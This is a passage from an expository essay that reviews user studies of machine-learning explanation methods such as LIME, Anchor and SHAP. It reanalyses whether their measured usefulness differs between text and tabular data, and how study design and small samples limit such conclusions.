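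3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the inputs from phase 2 again, with no explanations in view.

In the counterfactual simulation test, participants saw an input, its true category, the model's output and an edited copy of the input. They then predicted the model's output for the edited copy. After 16 or 32 predictions, they repeated the test with the same inputs and edits, but also saw an explanation of the model's output for each original input.

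One item shows how hard this can be. A review called a film "a cynical and serious look at teenage boys", and the edited copy changed this to "a crass and deliberate look". The model had labelled the original negative. LIME's weights, including −0.18 for "cynical", added up to a score of 0.41, and any score below 0.5 is negative. Removing "cynical" would raise the score to 0.59, which is positive. But "crass" might lower it just as much, and LIME gives no weight for a word that wasn't in the original.

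Hase and Bansal built four controls into their tests. First, they never asked participants to predict an output that an explanation had already revealed. LIME's explanations include an estimate of the model's output, so anyone who sees one beside a test input can read the answer from it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on models that process images, uses a similar test and notes that hiding the explanations forces people to learn the model's rules beforehand.

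Participants also made predictions without explanations, after seeing the same examples. Without this baseline, researchers would credit the explanations with whatever people can work out from examples and common sense.

Another control deals with people who guess the true category instead of the model's output. The film-review model was right about 81% of the time, so on an ordinary sample of reviews, someone who judged every review correctly and ignored the model would predict its output 81% of the time. Hase and Bansal chose items so that the model was wrong on half of them, which reduces the score from this strategy to 50%. This matters for comparing data types, because most people can judge the sentiment of a review but few can reliably guess a stranger's income from a record. Without balancing, the text model could seem easier to predict for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations.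 (The cost is that mistakes count for much more in the test than they would in normal use.)

Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they could skip items, researchers would judge a method with narrow explanations only on the few inputs those explanations cover. Suppose an Anchor rule applies to 10 of 100 reviews. A participant who answers only those 10 and gets 9 right scores 90%. If the participant must also guess on the other 90 and gets half right, the score is 54%. Rules about words often apply to few new texts, so skipping could make Anchor look better on text than it is.

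Later researchers haven't always adopted these controls. In a forward test in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), people predicted a model's output for an item after seeing an explanation of that same item, and the models were right on 80% to 90% of the items. People could do well on this test by reading the output off the explanation or by guessing the true category.

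Even with all four controls, an explanation's value on a given item can depend on which words the edit changes. The model had labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. The edit changed it to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". This kept LIME's two positive words, "funny" and "moment", and replaced "sucks" with a word of similar meaning, so a reader of LIME's explanation would expect the output to stay positive, and it did. Among people with LIME or prototype explanations, correct answers rose from 3 out of 6 to 5 out of 6.

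On the "bittersweet" review, by contrast, the edit replaced words that Anchor's and LIME's explanations depended on. The counterfactual input did not help much either, because participants could not know whether replacing "bittersweet" with "sappy" was like replacing it with "teary". Hase and Bansal picked these two items as illustrations, so the items suggest how explanations succeed and fail on text, but not how often.

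The researchers edited the two types of data differently. In the income records, they changed one to three columns to random values. In the reviews, they usually replaced up to five words with words that people use in similar ways, which often produced sentences that no reviewer would write. Half of the edits to each data type changed the model's output, but this doesn't make the two tests equally hard. The different editing methods could explain part of any difference in gains.

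Forward simulation also tests memory. Some participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. This may be a bigger problem with text, where few words recur from one review to the next. Prototype explanations seemed to help only in the counterfactual test, where participants could look at them while answering.

### Ratings and correct predictions

Ratings are much easier to collect than predictions, so they would be convenient if they showed which explanations help. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 whether each explanation showed them why the system reached its output. Ratings were generally higher for tables than for text, and only one of the five methods, prototypes, scored lower on tables (4.20 compared with 4.45). Anchor averaged 4.99 on tables and 3.86 on text, and LIME averaged 5.36 and 4.78. LIME's averages have margins of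 error of 0.63 on tables and 1.47 on text, so the difference of 0.58 could easily be due to chance.

Hase and Bansal then checked whether people who rated an explanation highly were more likely to make a correct prediction in the counterfactual test. They estimated how much more accurate people were when they gave a rating of 5 instead of 4. The 95% interval was −2.9 to +5.2 percentage points on text (640 responses) and −2.6 to +5.3 points on tables (515 responses). Both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't demonstrate a link between ratings and correct predictions.

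This result doesn't rule out a modest link either. If accuracy rose by 4 points with each step in the ratings, people who rated an explanation 6 would be 8 points more accurate than people who rated it 4, which is enough to be useful. Some people generally give higher ratings than others, so Hase and Bansal also measured each rating relative to the person's own average. On text, a rating one standard deviation above that average was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3.9 and +12.2 points, so the effect could be larger.

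In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants answered questions about short texts with help from a virtual agent, and those who found the agent more explainable also performed better (p = 0.01). However, they saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and rated the agent only at the end, so people who had done well may have given the agent some of the credit and rated it higher.

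Even if ratings were really linked to accuracy, they would be a weak test of transfer. At the top of the interval for tables, LIME's advantage of 0.58 rating points would correspond to only about 3 points of accuracy. That calculation also assumes that a 5 means the same thing on both data types, but people may rate explanations higher on tables just because they look tidier.

People can also read too much into an explanation that is easy to understand. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four types of explanation and tested whether they could tell what each one conveyed and what it left unspecified. Participants best understood what feature importance scores and pictures of the model's decision boundaries conveyed. But they were also most likely to draw unsupported conclusions from these explanations, and those who did tended to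 be overconfident. Asking people whether an explanation is clear would not detect these misreadings.

### How well people decide with the model's help

Many people who use a model at work don't need to predict its output, because they can see it. A loan officer, for example, sees the model's recommendation and has to decide whether to follow it. Comparing the accuracy of these decisions with and without the AI does not isolate the effect of the explanation, because a good recommendation can improve decisions by itself.

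In Buçinca and colleagues' second experiment, people were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its advice, and 74% with its advice and an explanation. The total gain has two parts:

74 − 46 = (68 − 46) + (74 − 68), or 28 = 22 + 6

Only the 6 points measure the usefulness of the explanations. To separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, researchers need a control group that gets the advice without an explanation.

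Without that group, a comparison between data types can give the wrong answer, as in this invented example:

| | No AI | Advice | Advice and explanation | Total gain | Gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 60% | 75% | 77% | 17 points | 2 points |
| Text | 60% | 65% | 69% | 9 points | 4 points |

The total gain is almost twice as large on the tabular data because the advice is better there, but the explanation adds twice as much on the text.

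Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar pattern with real data, although both datasets were tables. They asked 300 crowd workers to judge either whether people had high incomes or whether criminal defendants would reoffend. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a model's advice, and 50 saw the advice with an Anchor rule explaining it. On income, both groups with advice did better than people working alone, but adding the explanation made no significant difference (p = 0.28). On reoffending, no two groups differed significantly.

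Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the advice-only group, they could have wrongly concluded that explanations improve decisions. They could also have concluded that Anchor works on income records and fails on criminal records. The difference more likely arose because the income model was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending model only about 69%. People judging reoffending were right about 64% of the time on their own, so the advice could not help them much.

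Comparing explanations with advice alone still leaves a problem, because an explanation may persuade people to follow the advice more often whether or not it is right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested this with 1,626 people on beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. They selected items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People with the AI's help were more accurate than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. The explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

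Whether they cancel depends on how accurate the AI is compared with people. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h a person's accuracy alone, and suppose that an explanation makes the person switch to the AI's answer in a random fraction d of cases. Then

change in accuracy = d × (a − h)

When an explanation persuades people to adopt an AI's answers whether or not they are right, the change in people's accuracy depends on how much more accurate the AI is than they are. If both are equally accurate, the change is zero. In earlier studies that Bansal and colleagues collected, people alone were right 65% of the time about incomes and the AI 75%, while on fake hotel reviews people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If an explanation persuaded people to adopt the AI's answer in a tenth of cases, their accuracy would rise by 1 point on incomes and 3.6 points on reviews. The explanation would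 seem more useful on text, although it was equally persuasive on both data types and didn't help anyone tell good advice from bad.

Researchers can detect this by reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. In the food experiment, overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of explanation. Only the separate figures showed that people caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates.

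Another approach is to show the explanation but withhold the model's answer. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, with 80 people in each condition. They highlighted the ten words with the largest weights but didn't show whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that would have revealed the model's answer. Explanations alone helped slightly, whereas showing the model's answer raised accuracy by about a fifth of its unaided level. When people could see the answer, adding an explanation had about the same effect as telling them that the model was very accurate, which suggests that the explanations worked partly by persuasion. Withholding the answer avoids this persuasion, but it changes the explanation being tested, because LIME normally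 shows the direction of each weight.

How an explanation is displayed may matter more for decisions than for predictions, because people making a decision can ignore an explanation that takes effort to use. Bansal and colleagues highlighted words in the reviews. They considered charts of feature weights better suited to tables than to text, where a reader would have to match each weight to its place in the passage. If LIME appears as a list of weights for both tables and text, it may help less with decisions about text partly because the list is awkward to use there.

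The best measure depends on what people need the explanation for. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested methods for three purposes: revealing how a model behaves, justifying its outputs, and helping people investigate uncertain outputs. The methods had different strengths, even though all the data was text. An auditor who wants to know how a lending model will treat future applicants needs a measure close to forward simulation. For a loan officer, the relevant measure is how accurate decisions are with the explanation compared with the model's advice alone.

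Prediction tests are easier to match across data types than decision tests, because researchers can balance the items so that guessing scores 50% on each type. The gain in a decision test depends partly on how good people and the model already are at the task. But prediction tests can miss differences that matter to someone who uses a model to make decisions, such as a loan officer. In the food experiment, people predicted the AI's answers equally well with both kinds of explanation, but when the AI was wrong, their own decisions were right 63% of the time with one kind and 48% with the other.

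## Comparing text with tables when each method has only a few users

Hase and Bansal ran the same kinds of prediction test on film reviews and income records. Only a few people tested each method on each type of data, so much of what Hase and Bansal found could be due to chance. Their published figures are detailed enough to check how much.

### The sample and the gains

Hase and Bansal paid 32 undergraduates $15 an hour. They excluded two who scored poorly on a screening test and one who finished far too quickly. That left 29, the number they give in the slides for their conference talk. Ten of them took a second test with a new dataset and a different explanation method, which brought the total to 39 tests.

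The researchers assigned people to the ten conditions at random until each condition had at least three complete tests, then gave the remaining participants the method that combined the other four. A complete test had up to 64 items, split evenly between the two kinds of simulation, although some people had time for only half as many or left early. Participants gave 2,166 responses in total, 1,144 on text and 1,022 on tables. LIME received 190 responses on text and 179 on tables, each about what three people would produce.

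Hase and Bansal's counterfactual method, Decision Boundary, also shows the edits one at a time. The Composite method combines Decision Boundary with LIME, Anchor and prototypes. The table gives each method's gain in percentage points, with the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

| Method | Gain on text | Gain on tables |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | 11.25 ± 8.83 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 |
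| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 |

Only LIME's interval on tables excludes zero (p = .014); for LIME on text, p = .834. Each figure combines the two kinds of simulation test, so the 11.25-point gain on tables does not show that LIME helped on both. Hase and Bansal also grouped the responses by test, combining text with tables. LIME's gains were then 5.70 points in forward simulation and 5.25 in counterfactual simulation, neither significant.

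In that second grouping, the only significant result was for prototypes in counterfactual simulation, with a gain of 9.53 ± 8.55 points (p = .032). In forward simulation, their estimated gain was −2.64 points. The 9.53 figure combines reviews and income records, so it doesn't show whether prototypes are equally useful on both.

Hase and Bansal wrote that methods that succeed on one kind of data "might not work equally well in another", and they asked readers to treat the results cautiously because the intervals were wide. They also noted that a method could be useful even if their experiment didn't measure its gain precisely enough to show it.

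### Testing the difference between LIME's two gains

Hase and Bansal did not publish a test of the difference between LIME's two gains, but a rough one needs only their published gains and intervals. Dividing each half-width by 1.96 gives a standard error of 4.51 points for LIME's gain on tables and 4.89 for its gain on text. Then

difference = 11.25 − 0.99 = 10.26 points

standard error = √(4.51² + 4.89²) ≈ 6.65 points

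The difference is about 1.5 times its standard error, which gives p ≈ .12 and a 95% interval from about −3 to 23 points. So the data are compatible with LIME helping 23 points more on tables, equally on both, or slightly more on text. They don't establish whether its usefulness transfers between the two. If the true difference were 10.3 points, an experiment this precise would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

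Gains with p-values as far apart as .014 and .834 can still not differ significantly from each other, as Gelman and Stern explain in their 2006 article on comparing significance levels. Gelman (2019), in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, gives the example of p = .2, which most researchers would ignore, and p = .005, which they would call strong evidence. The estimates behind these p-values lie 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, a gap of 1.53. If both estimates come from identical experiments, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large as that of either estimate, so the gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which chance can easily produce.

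By the same arithmetic, LIME's p-values correspond to gains about 0.2 and 2.5 standard errors from zero. Dividing the difference of 2.3 by √2 gives about 1.6, close to the result of the direct calculation.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is not a good substitute for this test, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. LIME's intervals overlap, running from −8.6 to 10.6 on text and from 2.4 to 20.1 on tables. They would separate only if the gains differed by 18.4 points (9.58 + 8.83), but a difference of 13.0 would already be significant. An article in The Psychologist gives the general rule that, for independent effects, two separate intervals are together about 40% wider than the interval for the difference.

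Experienced researchers also make the mistake of comparing significance levels instead of testing the difference between effects. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011) reviewed 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which this mistake was possible. Of these, 78 tested the difference correctly and 79 did not. The reviewers were convinced that the missing test would have been significant in about a third of the faulty cases, so a claim based on this mistake can still be true. In the other two thirds, the published information was not enough to tell. For LIME, there is enough published information to test the difference, and it is not significant.

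The experiment does not establish that LIME is better than any of its competitors, even on tables. LIME's gain on tables is 6.2 points larger than Anchor's, with a standard error of 6.3. It is 10.9 points larger than Composite's gain, the smallest of the five, but that difference has a standard error of 6.9 (p ≈ .11). Concluding that LIME is the only method that helps on tables would repeat a mistake that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues also describe, in which researchers find a significant effect in one brain area but not in its neighbours and conclude that the effect is specific to that area.

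### The independence assumption

The formula for the standard error assumes that the errors in the two gains are unrelated. If they have a correlation r, the formula becomes

standard error = √(4.51² + 4.89² − 2 × r × 4.51 × 4.89)

The difference between two gains is more precise when the gains are positively correlated. If the same people had used LIME on both data types, for example, those who were quick to learn might have gained more on both, and subtracting one gain from the other would remove part of that variation. But anyone who took a second test used a different method, so nobody contributed to both of LIME's gains. The two data types also have no items in common.

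The estimates could still be somewhat dependent, because Hase and Bansal estimated starting accuracy jointly across methods, and an error in one method's starting accuracy can affect another's. LIME's difference would be significant at the .05 level only if r were at least 0.38, which seems high for groups made up of different people.

Dependence matters more when comparing several methods at once. Someone who tested LIME on text and later Anchor on tables contributes to the difference between text and tables for both methods. Everyone who worked on the same data type also saw the same items. If explanations happened to work poorly for some reviews, those reviews would have lowered the text gains of all five methods together. Hase and Bansal used the same items so that differences between items could not be mistaken for differences between methods. They acknowledge that each additional test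 therefore adds less information, which makes the intervals wider than they could have been.

### When the ranking nearly reverses

The methods' order on tables is almost the opposite of their order on text. Composite and Prototype rank first and second on text but last and second to last on tables. LIME moves from fourth to first, Decision Boundary moves from fifth to second, and Anchor is third on both. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is

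1 − 6 × (16 + 4 + 0 + 9 + 9) / (5 × 24) = −0.9

The numbers in the first bracket are the squared changes in rank. A developer who saw only this correlation might conclude that the best method for text is a poor choice for tables.

However, ranks ignore how far apart the gains are. On text, Composite leads Prototype by 0.12 points, which is less than the effect of a single response. On tables, Decision Boundary leads Anchor by 0.26 points. Swapping the order within both pairs would change the correlation from −0.9 to −0.6.

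In the experiment, the best and worst estimated gains are 5.7 points apart on text and 10.9 on tables. If all five methods had the same true gain and each estimate had a standard error of about 5 points, the best and worst estimates would still be about 12 points apart on average. The methods may therefore be equally good on each type of data, and the reversal in their order may be due to chance.

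If all the methods were equally useful, a correlation of −0.9 or lower would still occur by chance in 5 of the 120 possible pairings of orders, or about 4%. A correlation of +0.9 or higher is equally likely, and readers would have found it just as striking, so the probability of a result this extreme in either direction is about 8%. The result is mildly surprising and would be worth checking in a new experiment.

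A heterogeneity test uses the sizes of the differences as well as their order. It starts from the same subtraction for every method:

| Method | Gain on tables − gain on text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 10.3 | −2.8 to 23.3 |
| Decision Boundary | 7.2 | −9.4 to 23.8 |
| Anchor | 3.3 | −9.4 to 16.0 |
| Prototype | −2.0 | −16.0 to 12.0 |
| Composite | −3.5 | −18.6 to 11.7 |

The average difference is 3.2 points when more precise estimates count for more. For each method, the test takes the distance from this average, divides it by the standard error of that method's difference, and squares the result. The sum is a statistic called Q:

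Q = 1.12 (LIME) + 0.22 (Decision Boundary) + 0.00 (Anchor) + 0.54 (Prototype) + 0.75 (Composite) ≈ 2.6

If the true difference were the same for all five methods, Q would average 4, the number of methods minus one, and would exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Chance alone would produce a value of at least 2.6 about 62% of the time (p ≈ .62), so the experiment provides no good evidence that some methods transfer better than others. But with only five differences, all imprecise, the test could easily miss real variation. Errors common to all the methods on one data type would also make the differences look more alike than they are.

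The average difference, unlike Q, can be used to judge whether explanations in general help more on tables than on text. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 9.5 points if the five differences are independent, so this question also remains unsettled.

### Intervals based on three or four people

These calculations assume that Hase and Bansal's intervals are reliable, but they may not be. The researchers used a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary in new samples by repeatedly drawing samples from the data already collected. They are drawn with replacement, so the same person or item can appear more than once in a sample.

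Treating every response as independent would be a serious mistake, because someone who misunderstands LIME may answer dozens of items badly, and all those responses are evidence about only one person. Hase and Bansal therefore resampled whole people and whole items within each condition. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes how this works. If one draw includes a participant twice and an item three times, that participant's response to that item counts six times.

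With only three people, the bootstrap gives a poor estimate of how much other people would vary, because it resamples only those three. There are 27 ordered ways to draw three people with replacement, and in 3 of them the same person is drawn every time.

Suppose explanations raise three people's accuracy by 0, 10 and 20 points. The mean gain is 10. The usual standard error is 5.8, but the bootstrap gives 4.7. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains that the bootstrap's standard error is too small by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), where n is the sample size. For three people, this factor is about 0.82.

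A larger problem is how many standard errors the interval should extend on each side of the average gain. The usual 1.96 is right when researchers know the spread of gains accurately. With three people, the estimate of the spread is so uncertain that a 95% interval based on the t distribution needs 4.30 standard errors. With four people, it needs 3.18. In the example, using 1.96 with the bootstrap standard error gives an interval from about 1 to 19 points, which appears to show that the explanations helped. The t interval runs from about −15 to 35 points.

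A nominal 95% interval can be computed as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. If people's gains are normally distributed and people are the only source of variation, this interval contains the true gain only about 75% of the time with three people and about 81% with four.

Economists have a similar problem when their data come in a few clusters, such as states or schools. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that standard tests can give too many false positives when there are 5 to 30 clusters. In their simulations, tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate could have a rate of 10%, and a modified bootstrap could bring it back to 5%. It recalculates the standard error in each draw, so the multiplier comes from the data. But a better bootstrap can't make up for having only three participants.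 One draw in nine consists of the same person three times, so the estimated variation between people is zero and the test statistic can't be calculated, because that requires dividing by the standard error.

Resampling both people and items also creates an error in the opposite direction. Owen (2007) studied this method in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* for data such as customers' ratings of films. The variance of an average comes from differences between people, differences between items, and the noise left in individual responses. In large datasets, the method estimates the first two accurately but counts the noise about three times, so its intervals tend to be somewhat too wide. Owen cites a proof that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for such data.

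When three people all answer the same 64 items, a similar calculation shows that the method counts the variance between people at only two thirds of its true size and the response noise at about 2.3 times its true size. If explanations help everyone about equally, most of the variation is response noise, and Hase and Bansal's intervals could be too wide. If some people gain a lot and others nothing, the intervals are probably too narrow. Three people are too few to tell which of these is true.

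In the pessimistic case, where differences between people account for most of the variation, the standard error for LIME on tables should be multiplied by 4.30 to get the interval. Even with the published standard error, the gain becomes 11 ± 19 points and p rises from .014 to about .13, so the experiment would not firmly establish that LIME helped on tables. The interval for the difference between tables and text would run from about −8 to 29 points, with p ≈ .20.

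### One striking result among ten

LIME's result on tables is also the most striking of the ten gains, and the more results researchers examine, the more likely it is that one will look impressive by chance. If none of the explanations had any effect and the ten results were independent, the probability that at least one would have a p-value of .014 or less is

1 − (1 − .014)¹⁰ ≈ .13

So about one experiment in eight would produce a result this strong by chance, and 40% would produce at least one p-value below .05. The prototype result (p = .032) is the strongest of another ten comparisons, and by the same calculation about 28% of experiments would produce a p-value at least that low. Those ten comparisons regroup the same responses, so they aren't an independent test of the methods.

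The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold falls from .05 to .005, and LIME's result (p = .014) no longer meets it. Someone who had planned from the start to test only LIME on tables would not need the correction and could keep the .05 threshold.

The difference between LIME's gains on text and tables also looks more impressive because it is the largest of the five methods' differences. If the true difference were zero for every method and the estimates were independent, at least one of the five would have a p-value of .12 or less about half the time.

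Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, challenge the focus on false positives behind such corrections. An alternative is a multilevel model, which analyses all the results together and moves each estimate towards the average, with the least precise estimates moving furthest. A correction makes it harder for a result to count as significant but doesn't change the estimate, whereas a multilevel model also reduces estimates that are probably too high.

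LIME's gain on tables probably is. The weighted average of the ten gains is 3.7 points. If the true gain were 3.7 in every condition, the highest of ten estimates this imprecise would be about 11 or 12 points on average. LIME's was 11.25. (The 3.7 points may themselves come from practice.)

How far a multilevel model moves the estimates depends on how much the true gains vary across the ten conditions. If their standard deviation is 4 points, LIME's estimated gain would fall from 11.3 to about 6.9 points on tables and rise from 1.0 to about 2.5 on text, so the difference would shrink from 10.3 points to about 4.4. If the true gains vary more, the estimates should move less. The ten estimated gains differ too little, compared with their errors, to show how much the true gains vary.

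### Gains from different starting points

The two gains would be hard to compare even with thousands of participants, because people started at 62.7% accuracy on text and 70.7% on tables. A ten-point gain from 71% may not be the same achievement as a ten-point gain from 63%, because fewer errors remain to be corrected.

One way to allow for this is to measure gains in log-odds. The log-odds of a correct prediction are the natural logarithm of its odds, which are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. Above 50% accuracy, each additional point adds more to the log-odds than the last. A 10-point gain adds 0.46 from the starting accuracy on text and 0.55 from the starting accuracy on tables.

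Whether an explanation appears to help more on text or on tables can depend on the scale used to measure the gain. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on text and from 80% to 88% on tables. The gain is larger on text in percentage points (10 compared with 8) but larger on tables in log-odds (0.61 compared with 0.44). The explanation also removes 40% of the errors on tables and only 25% on text. Someone who needs as many correct predictions as possible could reasonably use percentage points, while log-odds might be better for judging whether the explanation is equally effective at different levels of difficulty.

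The scale also affects what counts as full transfer. In the earlier example, accuracy rose from 70% to 80% on tables and from 60% to 70% on text, so the interaction was zero because both gains were 10 percentage points. In log-odds, the gains are 0.54 and 0.44, so the interaction is no longer zero. Because small interactions can appear or disappear depending on the scale, researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

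For LIME, the choice matters less:

| Data type | Before | With LIME | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.7% | 63.7% | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Tables | 70.7% | 82.0% | 11.3 | 0.63 |

LIME's gain is larger on tables than on text on both scales. Participants had less room to improve on tables, so a ceiling on accuracy can't explain why they gained less on text. The gains differ by about 0.59 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.37 if we treat the starting accuracies as exact. The difference is again about 1.6 times its standard error (p ≈ .11).

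The starting accuracies are imprecise because only a few people took each test. If three people do badly on the first test by bad luck, they will probably do better on the second even if the explanations are useless. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Hase and Bansal reduced the problem by pulling low starting accuracies towards the average for all participants. They also checked the conditions with the largest gains for each data type and kind of test. Starting accuracy was above average in all but one of these conditions, and within 1.15 points of average in that one. Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain LIME's gain on tables.

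The experiment gives researchers a good reason to test whether LIME's usefulness transfers from tables to text. The estimated difference of 10 points would matter to anyone choosing a method, and LIME's reliance on deleting words is a plausible cause. But the experiment does not prove that LIME's usefulness fails to transfer, so its benefit for text classifiers remains unknown.

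## Separating data type from task, dataset and users

Hase and Bansal used one set of film reviews to represent text and one set of income records to represent tables. The text and table experiments differed in data type, but also in the task, the model, the number of features, how the researchers edited the test items, and how much participants already knew about the subject. Any of these differences could have changed LIME's gain. Statisticians call this confounding, and no analysis of the same data can separate the effects because the differences all occur together.

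Testing more participants would not help, because the comparison has three parts:

observed difference = effect of data type + difference between the two datasets + sampling error

More participants reduce only the sampling error. Suppose data type has no effect, but LIME's true gain varies with a standard deviation of 5 points among table datasets and also among text datasets. If we chose one dataset of each type at random, the difference between their gains would have a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. The gains would be at least 10 points apart about one time in six, even with unlimited participants. Nobody has measured the real variation, but experiments that keep the data type fixed suggest it is not negligible.

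Collecting many studies does not necessarily remove the confounding, because researchers tend to reuse the same few tasks. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reviews experiments on decisions made with an AI's advice. Three of its feature-importance studies involve predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and two involve predicting income. Its text studies include tasks such as detecting deceptive reviews and toxic language. Comparing tables with text across such studies therefore partly means comparing predicting facts about strangers with judging language.

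### Different results on the same type of data

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations on two tasks that both used tables. In one, people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, whether the main trees in an area were spruce or fir. Wang and Yin chose these tasks because laypeople know more about one than the other. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending.

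The reoffending experiment had 782 participants and the forest experiment had 561. Each had five conditions: a control group without explanations, two forms of feature attribution, similar cases, and counterfactual inputs. Each participant made 32 judgements. For each judgement, they gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Wang and Yin tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognize when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong.

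The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. On the forest task, which people knew little about, many of the explanations achieved none of these three aims. If Wang and Yin had compared only the forest task, as their example of tabular data, with a familiar text task, they could easily have concluded that explanations fail on tables.

Prior knowledge is a plausible reason for the difference, but the experiments don't isolate it. Each level of knowledge had only one task, and the tasks also differed in their models and columns. Alufaisan and colleagues' comparison of income records with criminal records has the same problem.

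Results also vary among text tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people made decisions with an AI's help, one on spotting deceptive text and the other on judging sentiment. All three kinds of explanation in the deception experiment reliably improved people's decisions. In the sentiment experiment, Bansal and colleagues had found no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence. The reanalysis concludes that the two tasks differed substantially in how much explanations could add to what people could do without them.

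Even the choice of items within a dataset can matter. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 501 people decided whether to pick mushrooms with help from an image classifier. Showing them similar cases improved their decisions the most overall, but the effects varied from one mushroom to another. Explanations seemed to work best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one. If an experiment included more items with such explanations for one data type than for another, it would find a larger gain for that data type.

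### The same fraud analysts in two experiments

Two experiments on fraud detection kept even more factors constant: the task, the data type, the participants and the explanation methods. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. A model made of many decision trees gave each payment a risk score, and the analysts accepted or declined payments whose scores fell in an uncertain middle range.

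The analysts worked first with the payment data alone, then with the data and the model's score, and finally with the data, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most influential features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME and from two feature attribution methods for decision trees, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP.

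*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment with the same three analysts, using payments they had not seen before. The table shows the results of both experiments.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Time, first experiment | Accuracy, follow-up | Time, follow-up |
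|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s |

In the first experiment, adding the score to the data made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy by 11 points. Explanations recovered between 5.5 and 8.7 of those points. In the follow-up, the score raised accuracy, and none of the explanations improved it significantly further. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds compared with the score alone (p = .01), and TreeInterpreter by about 14 (p = .03).

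The methods' ranking by speed also changed. In the first experiment, analysts decided significantly faster with TreeInterpreter than with LIME. In the follow-up, LIME had the shortest average time of the three methods, though the differences among them were not significant. If the same reversal had appeared between tabular and text data, a reader might well have attributed it to the data type.

In their follow-up, Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several parts of Jesus and colleagues' design to make it more like the analysts' work. For example, they lowered the share of fraudulent payments from 50% to its actual level of about 15%. At that level, someone who approves every payment is right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. The score raised accuracy mainly because analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments (12.0% instead of 18.7%). They caught about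 the same share of the fraud (49.3% compared with 48.6%).

The follow-up therefore measured the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have brought in. Under its main assumptions, approving a fraudulent payment costs three times the payment's value, and blocking a legitimate one costs 0.8 times. Missing one $1,000 fraud would cost $3,000, while wrongly blocking ten $50 purchases would cost $400, even though the first is one error and the second is ten when calculating accuracy. The loss was 9.5% with the data alone and 8.9% with the score. With explanations it was between 9.7% and 11.6%, but none of these results differed significantly from the result with the score alone.

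Analysts in the follow-up could also pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they could at work. The researchers assumed this took another 600 seconds. Analysts passed on 5.9% of payments with the data alone and 2.2% with the score, so about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved came from passing on fewer payments. In the first experiment, analysts could only accept or decline, so the score could not have saved time in this way.

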